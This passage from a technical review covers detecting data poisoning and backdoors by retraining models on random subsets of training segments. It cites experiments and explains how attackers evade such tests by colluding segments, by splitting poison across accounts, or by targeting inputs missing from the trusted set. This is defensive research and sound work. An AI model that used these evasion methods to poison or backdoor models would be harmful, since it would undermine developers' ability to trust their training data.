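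$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log K}{M}}$$

The number of models needed therefore grows as *k* log *K*. This is because each result rules out many combinations of harmful segments at once, much as in testing mixed batches to find a few faulty items.

The constant matters in practice. In the main experiments of Lin and colleagues, *M* was 8 to 48 times *k* log₂ *K*. With 10,000 segments and ten culprits, that means 1,100 to 6,400 models, fewer than the 13,300 in the table. With 100 culprits, it means 11,000 to 64,000. Each model trains on half the data on average, so even 1,100 of them process as much data as 550 trainings on the full set, compared with 20 to 57 for random subsets of 15 segments.

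To reduce training time, Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, briefly retraining the finished model on each subset instead of starting again. This cut the time per model from 108.5 to 7.9 seconds on CIFAR-10, but the results were noisier. In a test with 20 poisoned images, the share of these that they found dropped from 58.8% to 0.8% with the same number of models. Using six times as many fine-tuned models raised it to 64.8%.

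### Poisoning experiments with the average marginal effect

Lin and colleagues poisoned several datasets, some by source and some by single image. Most attacks planted a trigger, such as a red square or a watermark. In the handwritten digit data, each malicious writer copied another person's data and labelled every digit as a 6. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet and review models. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sources that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned sources that the method flagged.

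| Training data | Sources | Poisoned sources | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, by writer | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| ImageNet photographs, by web address | 5,025 | 5 | 739 | 100% | 78% |
| Amazon book reviews, by user or group of users | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, single images | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, single images | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |

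The ImageNet result is the most impressive because it took about one model for every seven sources, and only 100 of the 1.2 million images were poisoned. The book review experiment took more models than there were sources.

All these figures assume that the developer already has an example of the misbehaviour. The measure was the model's score for the attacker's chosen label on a test input that the model had misclassified. Only the poisoned segments have much effect on this score, so the assumption that few segments matter fits well. It fits general accuracy less well, because every clean segment contributes a little.

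The regression did much better than simple averages in most of these tests. Lin and colleagues set the threshold for the averages so that both methods found the same share of the poison. Precision on the book reviews was then 98% for the regression and 6% for the averages. On ImageNet it was 100% for the regression and 94% for the averages. In one experiment on 4,960 images, the averages did better.

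Including each segment in a subset with probability one half, as Data Banzhaf does, cut recall on the handwritten digits from 79% to 8% with the same multiple of *k* log₂ *K*. A random half of the data usually contains about five of the ten poisoned writers, which may be enough for the attack to work with or without any particular one.

To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues add a "knockoff" for each source, a dummy variable drawn in the same way but with no influence on the training data. Any weight the regression gives a knockoff is due to chance, so the knockoffs show how large a source's weight must be to indicate a real effect. This needs no extra models or legitimate segments. However, it tests only whether an effect is real, and a legitimate but mediocre sensor has a real effect too. Calibration on legitimate segments is still needed to tell whether the effect is unusually large.

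The method can also work at two levels. Lin and colleagues divided about 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups and hid 15 poisoned reviewers in two of them. They built each subset by picking groups at random, then picking reviewers at random within those groups. They used regression to find bad groups first, then searched for bad reviewers only within the flagged groups. With 1,500 models, they found 60% of the poisoned reviewers at nearly 100% precision, while a search without groups had not yet found any. A developer could use the same approach to find a bad website and then the bad pages on it, or a hacked account and then the month of the hack.

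### Choosing a design

For one named suspect, the paired test is the best choice because pairing removes much of the noise and there are no other suspects to share the backgrounds with. For ten suspects, sharing backgrounds requires training 220 models instead of 400. The developer can also test 20 legitimate segments on the same backgrounds by training another 400 models. Chance effects common to all the segments then shift the threshold along with the scores.

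How to find a few bad sources among thousands depends on the symptom. A developer with examples of a specific failure can use the average marginal effect, if there is enough compute to train on large subsets. If the model is just less accurate than it should be, it makes more sense to screen all the segments with small random subsets and then run paired tests on the ones that look worst. Retesting the worst 300 of 10,000 segments on 20 shared backgrounds requires training 6,020 models, which brings the total to about 19,300. As with the two-stage screening described earlier, the final verdict should use only the retests.

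A developer who wants a score for every segment, for example to decide how much to pay each supplier, can use the random subsets alone, training on more of them so that each segment appears more often, until the ranking stabilizes. Datamodels take more computation, which is worthwhile when the developer also wants to predict the effect of removing whole groups of segments.

Keeping the trained models is useful in all these designs. The subsets don't depend on the measure, so a developer who discovers a new kind of failure can evaluate the old models on it without training new ones. Lin and colleagues evaluated their 739 ImageNet models on 40 test images in about 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

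## Which harmful segments does the test catch, and which does it miss?

The test catches a harmful segment only if adding it to random other segments lowers performance on the trusted set. Attacks that make a model worse at nearly everything usually do this, but an attack on a few chosen inputs may not. An attacker who controls several segments can also use some of them to hide the others.

### Broad attacks and attacks on one email

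The clearest success is the 2008 spam experiment by Nelson and colleagues. RONI caught all 105 dictionary attack emails, 15 from each of seven variants, and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails, because the attack emails did clearly more damage. With only 120 ordinary emails tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Those emails were all spam, so the experiment also didn't measure how often RONI rejects unusual legitimate mail.

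RONI failed against a narrower attack in the same paper. In this attack, a company competing for a contract sends the victim spam containing words it expects in a competitor's bid, such as the names of the competitor's products. The filter trains on this spam and later blocks the bid. In a simulated inbox of 5,000 emails, 300 attack emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target emails, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in them. RONI couldn't distinguish these attack emails from ordinary spam, because the bid hadn't arrived and the validation emails didn't resemble it.

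A trusted set shows only the harm that it samples. If an attack affects a share *q* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random trusted items include none of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If an attack affects one email in a thousand, a trusted set of 50 emails has a 95% chance of containing none of the affected ones. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 emails. Even then, the set contains only about three affected emails, and a filter that gets all three wrong loses just 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Running more trials on the same trusted set doesn't help, because each trial lacks the same emails.

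In their patent application, Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues argue that testing whole segments reduces the need for good coverage, because a segment has a larger effect than a single point. This is true only if the trusted set contains some affected items. Otherwise, the harm score is about zero however large the segment is.

Some attacks fall between these extremes. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González simulated an attack that made a handwritten-digit classifier confuse 6 and 9. The error between these two digits rose from 12% to 25%, but the overall error changed much less because the other eight digits were unaffected. They therefore recommend a separate check for each class. Their own check, which needs no retraining, rejects a new training example if the current model gives the example's label a probability below 10%.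 In their experiment, this completely removed the attack's effect.

A developer who tests segments can similarly calculate a separate harm score for each class, or for each pair of classes that an attacker might want to confuse. This takes no extra training, but even ten digits form 45 pairs, and each additional score is another chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be stricter.

### Poison aimed at one input

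*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) showed that an attacker can control a network's answer on one specific test image without lowering its overall performance, and without controlling the labels of the poisoned examples. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for measuring the harm from such an attack.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) tested defences against an attack of this kind on four systems: an image classifier, a detector of malicious Android apps, a predictor of which software flaws hackers will exploit, and a predictor of data breaches. The attack uses many poisoned examples that each have little effect alone. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, how much of its performance the model kept, and the share of successful attacks that two defences undid. A dash means the defence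 gave no result.

| System | Successful attacks | Average number of poisoned examples | Performance kept | Undone by RONI | Undone by target-aware RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70% | 16 | 97% | – | – |
| Android apps | 50% | 77 | 99% | 0% | 15% |
| Exploits | 6% | 7 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Data breaches | 34% | 18 | 98% | – | 20% |

RONI did not undo any attack on the two systems where it gave results. The comparison is partly unfair because Suciu and colleagues used a version of RONI that works without a trusted set. But the models kept 97% to 100% of their performance, so testing on even a good trusted set would have revealed little. Neither defence was practical for the image classifier, where each would have needed more than 50,000 training runs per threshold.

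The target-aware version starts with a known mistake, meaning an input that the model got wrong and its correct answer. It then works as follows:

1. Draw small random subsets of the training data, keeping only those that produce a model with the correct answer on this input.
2. Add one suspect example to each subset and train again.
3. Count how many of the new models get the input wrong.
4. Reject the example if this share exceeds a threshold.
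5. Go through the remaining examples again with lower thresholds.

In experiments, Suciu and colleagues found that single examples had a noticeable effect only when the subsets were small, which supports using small backgrounds.

The target-aware test still missed most of the attacks, because the poison's effect comes from many examples combined. No single example changed the answer in many subsets, and the attacker had discarded any example with too large an effect of its own. Lower thresholds caught more of the poison but also rejected more harmless examples. On the exploit predictor, where the test did best, cleaning the data reduced the model's F1 score to 67% of its original value, although the attack itself had not measurably lowered it.

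Testing segments would help if the poisoned examples share a source and so fall in the same segment. Suppose all 77 poisoned apps come from one developer account. Adding that account to a small background adds all 77 at once, and their combined effect is visible. If they come from 77 different accounts, testing segments has no advantage over testing single examples. The second case is realistic, since the attacker in the simulated attack on the exploit predictor posted from a network of Twitter accounts.

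### Measuring the feared behaviour

The best response to a targeted attack is to measure the behaviour the developer is worried about. Lin and colleagues did this in the experiments in the previous section and found 78% to 97% of the poisoned sources. But both they and the target-aware test started with an input the model had already got wrong. This works for investigating an incident, but a developer who wants to prevent one has to guess what the attacker will target.

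Developers can sometimes easily guess what an attacker will target. For example, an organisation that expects bids for a contract can write sample bids from each likely bidder and check whether adding a segment makes the filter block them. This should expose the attack that RONI missed. A general chatbot has too many possible targets to test them all, and a backdoor's trigger can be almost any phrase, so a low harm score is evidence only about the behaviours that the developer measured.

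### The experiments with whole segments

Baracaldo and colleagues tested segments from simulated devices on two kinds of data. The first was synthetic, with two features and two classes, and they poisoned it by mislabelling legitimate points and moving them towards the opposite class. The second consisted of handwritten 4s and 0s, with poisoned examples optimised by an algorithm to damage the classifier. Both experiments used support vector machines. After filtering, the researchers trained a final model on the remaining data and measured its accuracy on separate clean examples.

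In the 2018 version of the synthetic experiment, Baracaldo and colleagues had ten honest devices and two compromised ones, and the defence needed 100 to 380 trusted points. On the digits, the twelve devices supplied only 120 examples in total. There, the defence improved results greatly with 90 trusted examples and made them nearly perfect with 150, while calibrated RONI needed at least 120 to help at all.

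These are good results, but the trusted sets were large compared with the training data. A developer with 150 trusted digits and 120 untrusted ones could train on the trusted digits alone. The researchers compared the defence with perfect detection, no defence and RONI, but not with this alternative.

Another experiment varied the number of compromised devices from one to seven out of ten, with 300 trusted points. The defence improved the final model in every case, whereas in the corresponding 2017 experiment it stopped helping when 50% of devices were compromised. The new threshold may explain the difference, since the 2017 version rejected a device on any positive harm score.

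A table in the 2017 paper by Baracaldo and colleagues shows the downside of that rule. It lists the final model's accuracy, in percent, in experiments where each of ten devices supplied 50 points.

| Compromised devices | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Segment test | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
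| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

With one compromised device, the defence did more harm than good, probably because it wrongly rejected honest devices, each with a tenth of the data. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that false alarms can be very harmful when segments are large. RONI can also reject honest data, but only one point at a time. At 30% and above, the undefended model was no better than a coin toss, so it was easy to beat. The 56.3% in the last row counts as an improvement, but it is still too low for the model to be useful.

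None of these experiments tests the random backgrounds, because ten or twelve devices are too few to need them. All the honest devices also sent the same kind of data, so the experiments don't show how the test treats an unusual but honest device. The patent application repeats the 2018 experiments and adds none with random backgrounds.

Other researchers have tested parts of the idea. Suciu and colleagues used small random subsets to judge single examples, while Lin and colleagues used much larger subsets to judge whole sources. Their results make it plausible that 10 to 20 random segments would work against broad attacks, but don't show how well.

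### Evaluation without a trusted set

A developer with no trusted data can split each segment in two, training on one part and evaluating on the other. But if a segment is poisoned, the evaluation data is poisoned too, which can raise the measured accuracy of a model that has learned the poison. This happened in the simulation in the first section, where removing the poison from training lowered the measured accuracy. Most of the poisoned points lay just above the correct dividing line but had the label of the class below it. The model trained with the poison reproduced those wrong labels, so it scored higher than the model trained without it, which classified the points correctly.

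This is why Baracaldo and colleagues leave out evaluation points that share an origin with the suspect segment's training points. The developer needs provenance data to identify them.

Other poisoned segments can still contaminate the evaluation data. Suppose they make up a share *r* of it. Removing the suspect raises accuracy on honest evaluation data by *g* and lowers it on the poisoned evaluation data by ℓ. The measured harm score is

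$$(1-r)\,g - r\,\ell$$

The loss ℓ can be much bigger than the gain *g* because the attacker can put many poisoned points close to the dividing line. Honest points lie all over the input space, and only a few are close enough to the line to change sides.

Suppose *g* is 4 percentage points and ℓ is 20. If two of twelve devices are poisoned, then when one is tested, the other supplies 1/11 of the remaining evaluation data, and the harm score is +1.8. If three are poisoned, the other two supply 2/11 and the score is −0.4, so each poisoned device looks useful. Having more poisoned devices also makes *g* smaller, because the ones left in the training data support the same false pattern.

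This would explain what Baracaldo and colleagues found on the digits. Their defence without trusted data improved the final model when one or two of the twelve devices were compromised, but not when three (25%) were. Another passage in the paper says the method still helps at 25%, but the patent application claims an improvement only below 25%, which agrees with the results section.

### Collusion between segments

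An attacker can create this contamination on purpose. In another simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, device A sends points that push the dividing line from about 0 to 4.54, and device B sends points that lie between the correct line and the shifted one. Removing A's data moves the line back towards the correct position, which puts B's points on the wrong side. Measured accuracy then falls from 89% to 78%, so A appears valuable. B can also place its points so that an honest device looks harmful.

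B's points lie where ordinary poison would, so the test can still catch B, and it reportedly did so in simulation. The proposed remedy is to recheck the other devices each time the test rejects one. Once B's points are removed from the evaluation data, they no longer hide A, and an honest device that B had made look harmful can be readmitted.

In the worst case, rechecking makes the number of tests grow with the square of the number of devices. If the developer rechecks everything after each of *d* rejections, *K* segments need about (*d* + 1)*K* tests. That is 36 tests for twelve devices and two rejections, and about a million for 10,000 segments and 100 rejections. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting the recheck with the devices whose points are closest to the shifted dividing line, because colluding devices are likely to be among them.

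Rechecking takes much less computation with random backgrounds. If the developer has kept the trained models, they can remove segment B from the evaluation data and score the same models again on the remaining points. They need to replace only the trials with B in the background, which are 1.5% of all trials when each background contains 15 of 1,000 segments.

Two colluding segments also have little influence over a large evaluation set. With 1,000 equal segments, B supplies 1/999 of the data used to judge A. Even if removing A makes the model get all of B's examples wrong, this can hide a gain of at most about 0.1 percentage points on honest data. An attacker who controls 10% of the segments can hide much more harm, up to about 2.2 points in each segment if ℓ is 20 points.

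A trusted set prevents this kind of collusion because the attacker has no points in it, but poisoned segments can still affect the background training data.

### Poisoned segments in the background

Suppose 10% of the segments in a large dataset are poisoned. The chance that *b* random segments are all clean is 0.9^*b*, which is 35% for ten segments and 12% for twenty. Most trials therefore compare two models that were both trained on poisoned data.

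Poisoned segments in the background can make the test more sensitive. In the averaging model, ignoring sampling error, a suspect with a bias of δ adds δ²/121, or 0.0083δ², to the squared error of a clean background of ten segments. If one of the ten already has the same bias, the suspect adds 0.0231δ², nearly three times as much, because squared error rises faster the further the prediction is from the truth. If 10% of the segments in random backgrounds have this bias, the average harm is 2.6 times as large as with clean backgrounds. If the one poisoned segment has the opposite bias, the suspect cancels it out and appears helpful.

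In other cases, the background already contains so much poison that the suspect can't make the model worse. In the 2017 table, three compromised devices out of ten were enough to make the undefended model no more accurate than a coin toss, so a trial with such a background shows no harm from a fourth. If 10% of all segments are poisoned, a background of ten reaches this 30% level in 7% of trials and a background of twenty in only 1%, though the larger background is also less likely to be completely clean. If 30% of all segments are poisoned, around 60% of backgrounds of either size reach that level.

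Backdoors can reach their full effect with far fewer poisoned segments. If one is enough to plant the backdoor, a second adds nothing, so the suspect segment's harm shows up only when the background is completely clean. With 10% of segments poisoned, the average harm falls to 35% of its clean-background value for backgrounds of ten segments and 12% for backgrounds of twenty. If the noise stays the same, the developer needs about eight times as many trials with ten background segments and 68 times as many with twenty.

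The target-aware test avoids this waste by using only subsets that give the correct answer before the suspect is added. A developer could do the same with segments by training a model on each background, checking it for the feared behaviour, and continuing only if the behaviour doesn't appear. Getting one usable background takes about three draws with ten segments per background, or about eight draws with twenty, and each discarded draw requires one training run. The backgrounds used to calibrate the test on legitimate segments must be selected the same way. If the developer doesn't know what behaviour to look for, the next best option is to run the test, remove the worst segments, and repeat the test with cleaner backgrounds.

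### Harm spread over several segments

An attacker can hide poison from the test by splitting it across several segments. In the averaging model, a segment with a bias of 0.5 has a harm score of +0.0019 on a clean background of ten. If the attacker instead gives four accounts a bias of 0.125 each, together they move the full model just as far, but each account alone scores −0.00004. The benefit of 100 extra readings outweighs the damage from such a small bias, so the test wrongly rates all four as slightly helpful, and running more trials only strengthens the evidence for that rating.

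If the developer adds all four accounts to the background as one group, the score is +0.0008 and the harm is visible, but it is hard to know which accounts belong together. Provenance can help if the accounts share something the attacker can't easily vary, such as a location, a firmware version or a payment method. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest segmenting by more than one such feature. Combining the features makes segments narrower, but testing them one at a time groups the same data in several ways, so grouping by firmware version may reveal an attack that grouping by account misses.

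Lin and colleagues' search by groups, described in the previous section, helps with this problem when many poisoned reviewers fall into a few groups, but it isn't enough by itself. If the developer forms the groups at random, an attacker with many accounts will have a few in each.

### Harm that needs two segments

Two segments can be harmless separately and harmful together, even when nobody intends harm. In the first section's hospital example, a model can learn to use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis only if it trains on X-rays from both hospitals.

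Small random backgrounds are poor at detecting such harm. Suppose segment A is harmful only in the presence of segment B, and the pair lowers accuracy by *h*. In a dataset of *K* segments, a background of *b* contains B with probability *b*/(*K* − 1), so A's harm score is

$$\frac{b}{K-1}\,h$$

For *b* = 15, *K* = 1,000 and *h* = 10 percentage points, the score is only 0.15 percentage points. If the harm needs two particular partners, both are in the background about 0.02% of the time, so the developer will probably never see the harm.

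A small background can miss a segment that is harmful only in combination with others, because it may leave those others out. When segments are redundant, leaving some out helps, because they would otherwise mask the harm from the one being tested. Testing every pair isn't practical, since 1,000 segments form 499,500 pairs. A developer who suspects that segment A is harmful only alongside segment B can put B in every background and test A against it. Otherwise, the only general remedy is to use larger backgrounds, which make each effect smaller and harder to measure.

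The problem is less serious for examples that do harm only together if they come from the same source, because the segment test always adds them as a group.

### Honest data that look harmful

The test can also reject data that the developer should keep. Suppose the air-quality regulator has one sensor in a mountain town, where pollution follows a different pattern from the rest of the country. Adding this sensor to 15 others raises accuracy on mountain readings by 20 percentage points and lowers it elsewhere by 0.5. The verdict then depends on how many mountain readings are in the trusted set:

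| Mountain readings in the trusted set | Harm score (points) |
|---|---|
| None | +0.50 |
| 2% | +0.09 |
| 5% | −0.53 |

The sensor and its effects are the same in every row. If the trusted set contains no mountain readings, the test measures the sensor's harm but not its benefit. The figures are invented, but the same thing can happen to data from a hospital that treats a rare disease or a website in a minority language, which are also the hardest sources to replace.

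More trials don't fix this, and calibration helps only if it includes similarly unusual legitimate segments. The developer needs enough trusted items from each important group and should calculate a separate harm score for each. If a sensor's data makes the model slightly worse elsewhere but much better in the mountains, the developer should examine it more closely before rejecting it.

Honest data can become unusual over time. Collinge and colleagues point out that making their check too strict leaves the model less able to adapt to natural changes in the data. The segment test has a similar weakness. When a new kind of factory opens, readings from the first sensor to record its emissions won't match a trusted set collected earlier, and the sensor may look poisoned. The regulator has to keep the trusted set up to date.

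Because of such mistakes, some researchers avoid deleting suspicious data. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, divide the training data among several models and let them vote, which limits the influence of any poisoned point. They tested this on two small datasets, flipping the labels of 2% to 11% of the points. In one, a dataset of molecules, the poisoned points were concentrated in one or two of three clusters, so removing them could remove much of a region of the data.

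Their results still favour deletion if the developer can identify the poison correctly. Removing exactly the poisoned molecules raised average recall, the share of positive cases the model found, from 0.793 to 0.841. Dividing the molecules among several models lowered recall to 0.722, even when the researchers specified which points were poisoned. In the email dataset, perfect removal raised recall from 0.804 to 0.874, while the best voting method that had to find the suspicious points itself raised it by about 0.02. Deletion loses this advantage when the developer deletes the wrong data, as the 2017 experiment with one compromised device shows.

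## Does harm in a small background predict harm in the full dataset?

A segment tested with 15 others of equal size supplies 1/16 of the training data in each trial. If the real dataset has 10,000 segments, it supplies only 1/10,000, a share 625 times smaller. The harm score measures the segment's effect at the larger share, but the developer needs to know its effect at the smaller one.

The decision determines which findings from a small background must also hold in the full dataset. A developer deciding whether to reject one segment needs its effect to have the same sign in both. Choosing the worst 100 of 10,000 segments requires the ranking to hold. The size of the effect matters when rejecting a segment has a downside, such as losing a supplier.

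### An example with averages

In the averaging model, with 100 readings per segment and no bias in the other segments, the ranking is the same at every background size because a segment with a larger bias always does more harm. The sign is almost as reliable, since a segment is harmful on a background of 15 if its bias exceeds 0.144 and in the full dataset if its bias exceeds 0.141. The amount of harm doesn't carry over. For the suspect with a bias of 0.5, it is about 390,000 times smaller in the full dataset than on a background of 15.

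The sign becomes less reliable if the other segments share a small error. Suppose all the other sensors read 0.01 too low and the suspect reads 0.5 too high, and ignore sampling error. On a background of 15, adding the suspect moves the prediction from −0.01 to +0.022, so the squared error rises. In the full dataset, it moves the prediction from −0.01 to −0.00995, which is slightly closer to the truth. The suspect does harm in any dataset of up to 25 segments and helps in any larger one. A correct test on a small background can therefore give the wrong sign for the full dataset. This is still a poor reason to keep a doctored sensor, since correcting the shared error would help far more.

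### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

Covert and colleagues found that, in real models, the effects of different data points shrink at different rates as the dataset grows. This can reverse a ranking of segments by harm. Suppose segment A does twice as much harm as segment B on a background of 15 segments, but A's effect falls as 1/*b*^1.5 and B's as 1/*b*, where *b* is the background size. They do equal harm on a background of 60, and in a dataset of 10,000 segments A does about a thirteenth as much harm as B.

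Covert and colleagues plotted the contributions of points with different exponents and found many such crossings. They tested whether the crossings matter in practice. They chose the 20 of 1,000 candidate points with the highest predicted contribution to a dataset of 100 points, and separately the 20 with the highest predicted contribution to a dataset of 1,000. They added each group to random datasets of both sizes and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The table shows the average accuracy gain in percentage points.

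| Data | How they chose the 20 points | Gain at size 100 | Gain at size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | For size 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 |
| | For size 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 |
| | At random | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews | For size 100 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| | For size 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| | At random | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Particle physics | For size 100 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| | For size 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
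| | At random | 0.44 | 0.03 |

On the photographs, the best data points for a small dataset were hardly better than random ones in a dataset ten times larger. The film reviews show a similar pattern, but on the particle-physics data both selections did equally well at size 1,000. A second experiment added 50 photographs to datasets of 200 and 2,000. At the larger size, the photographs chosen for the smaller size gained 0.11 points, compared with 0.05 for random photographs and 0.16 for those chosen for the larger size.

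These experiments selected the most helpful points, so they don't show whether the most harmful ones change rank as often. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume that the worst 100 segments on backgrounds of 15 are also the worst 100 in the full dataset.

In logistic regression on two datasets, distance from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other, partly explained the different rates. Contributions faded more slowly for points close to the boundary. A small dataset leaves the whole boundary uncertain, so every point helps place it, while in a large dataset only nearby points still make a difference. If the same holds for harmful points, a small background understates the relative importance of poison placed near the boundary.

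### Testing at two or three background sizes

If a segment's effect follows a power law, a developer can measure it on small backgrounds and extrapolate to the full dataset. Covert and colleagues tried this on single film reviews with logistic regression. They fitted the law on datasets of 100 to 1,000 points and predicted contributions in datasets up to ten times larger. Beyond 2,500 points, R² dropped because the real contributions shrank faster than predicted, so the extrapolation overstated their size. The rank correlation between predicted and real contributions stayed high.

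For segments, this suggests running the test at two background sizes, *b*₁ and *b*₂. If the harm scores are *H*₁ and *H*₂ and have the same sign, the exponent and the predicted harm in a dataset of *K* segments are

$$\alpha = \frac{\log(H_1/H_2)}{\log(b_2/b_1)}, \qquad H_{\text{full}} \approx H_2\left(\frac{b_2}{K-1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the forum example, the suspect account scored +1.2 points with 15 background accounts. If it scores +0.4 with 45, the exponent is 1, and the predicted harm among 1,000 accounts is 0.018 points.

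This prediction is very uncertain. Even if both scores have a standard error of only 0.1 points, a 95% interval for the predicted harm runs from about 0.003 to 0.12 points. With as much spread as in the forum example, reaching that standard error takes about 100 trials with 15 background accounts. The extrapolation can show that the account is unlikely to lower the final model's score by a whole percentage point, but it can't distinguish a negligible effect from a small one.

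Two scores always fit a power law exactly, so the developer needs a third background size to check whether the law holds. The third size can also reveal a change of sign, like the one in the example with the low-reading sensors. The formula can't predict such a change because a power law never crosses zero. If the score changes sign between two sizes, or falls towards zero much faster than before, the developer should test on larger backgrounds instead of extrapolating.

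Redundant data can make the method fail even with three sizes. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a point keeps its full value until the dataset contains a near-duplicate, then loses all of it. Suppose a segment has ten near-duplicates among 10,000 segments. A random background of 15 contains none of them 98.5% of the time, and a background of 45 contains none 95.6% of the time, so the average effect barely changes between the two sizes. The formula predicts that more than 80% of the effect remains in the full dataset, when none does.

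The evidence for extrapolation comes from single points, simple models and datasets of at most about 10,000 points. The exponents also depend on the model. Covert and colleagues compared the same points' exponents across logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks, and found correlations from −0.04 to 0.50. A developer therefore can't measure the exponents with a simple classifier and apply them to a neural network.

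### Comparing datasets with small models

Developers of large language models usually shrink the model as well as the data, because training a full-sized model for every trial is too expensive. Several groups have tested whether such small runs predict large ones, but they compared whole datasets, which differ far more than the same dataset with and without one small segment.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four picked by selection methods. Their largest model had 760 million parameters. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss. With a small model of 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, the correlation was generally high. With 40 million parameters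 and 370 times less compute, it remained high on four test sets but was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

The losses of small models were informative even on tasks where their accuracy was no better than guessing. A background too small for comparing accuracy may therefore still be large enough for comparing losses, if the loss is measured on the task that matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that loss on generic text correlates poorly with performance on specific tasks.

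Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did in about 80% of pairs. On several benchmarks, scoring models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, raised the figure above 80% with only 0.01% of the large model's compute. Reliability varied greatly between tasks. Very small models gave reliable comparisons on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models.

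Magnusson and colleagues also fitted curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolated them to a billion parameters. None of the eight methods they tried chose datasets more accurately than comparing models of one size trained with the same compute. Their curves relate performance to model size and training compute, not a segment's effect to its background, so this result doesn't refute the rule of testing at several background sizes. It does suggest using the extra sizes mainly to check whether segments' effects change sign or rank.

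### The learning rate can reverse the verdict

Small runs can also rank datasets differently from large ones because of the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 datasets, including six made by leaving one source out of the Pile, a large collection of text. They ranked the datasets using models of 70 to 125 million parameters, then trained larger models of up to a billion parameters with settings tuned separately for each dataset, which is closer to how engineers work in practice.

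The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, and on many kinds of text it was near zero or negative. In one comparison, raising the learning rate slightly reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset, one of which had more duplicates removed. At learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, the rank correlation rose above 0.92.

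Wang and colleagues explain this with a single training step. If *g* is the gradient of the training loss, *g*ₜ the gradient of the loss on the trusted data, *Q* the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, and η the learning rate, the step changes the trusted loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_t\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} Q\, g$$

The first term depends on whether the training data push the model in a direction that also helps on the trusted data. The second depends on the curvature of the loss and grows faster than the first as the learning rate rises, so at a high learning rate it can reverse the ranking that the first term alone would give. At a tiny learning rate, only the first term matters, and its ranking tends to be similar in small and large models.

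A developer can repeat some trials of the segment test at a much lower learning rate. If the sign of the harm score changes, the original result may reflect the training settings more than the segment. The evidence for low learning rates covers only single-pass training, whereas models trained on small backgrounds often make many passes through the data.

### Data that harm small models and help large ones

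Whether a segment helps or harms can also depend on the size of the model and how long it trains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text with training on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text, after many passes through the data. The documents that the filters remove would therefore look harmful in a test with the smallest model, even though they help a larger model that trains for long enough.

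They found the same reversal when they added web documents with the words in random order, in amounts of up to eight times the original data. These documents made the smallest model worse. But for a model with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, every mixture except the one with the most shuffled text gave better results than the original data alone. This is probably because shuffled documents still show which words occur together, and a larger model can use this information without confusing shuffled text with ordinary text.

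These models had run short of fresh data, which makes even poor data more useful. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a milder version of the same shift in models that saw each document only once. Keeping only the top 3% of documents gave the best results with little compute, while keeping the top 30% was best with at least a hundred times as much. Documents ranked between these cut-offs can therefore seem harmful in a small run even though they help in a large one.

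The opposite error is also possible, since a small model may fail to learn something harmful that a large one would learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt changes in how much models learn from a source as the model grows or as the source's share of the data increases. False facts in a segment could therefore have no effect on the small model in a trial even though the full-sized model would learn them.

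Mohri and colleagues note that one can construct data that really are harmful, such as false text that looks like high-quality writing, though they found little of it in web text. Their results are therefore a reason to distrust a positive harm score for data that are merely messy, but they aren't evidence that deliberately poisoned data become harmless in a large model.

### Backdoors that depend on the number of poisoned documents

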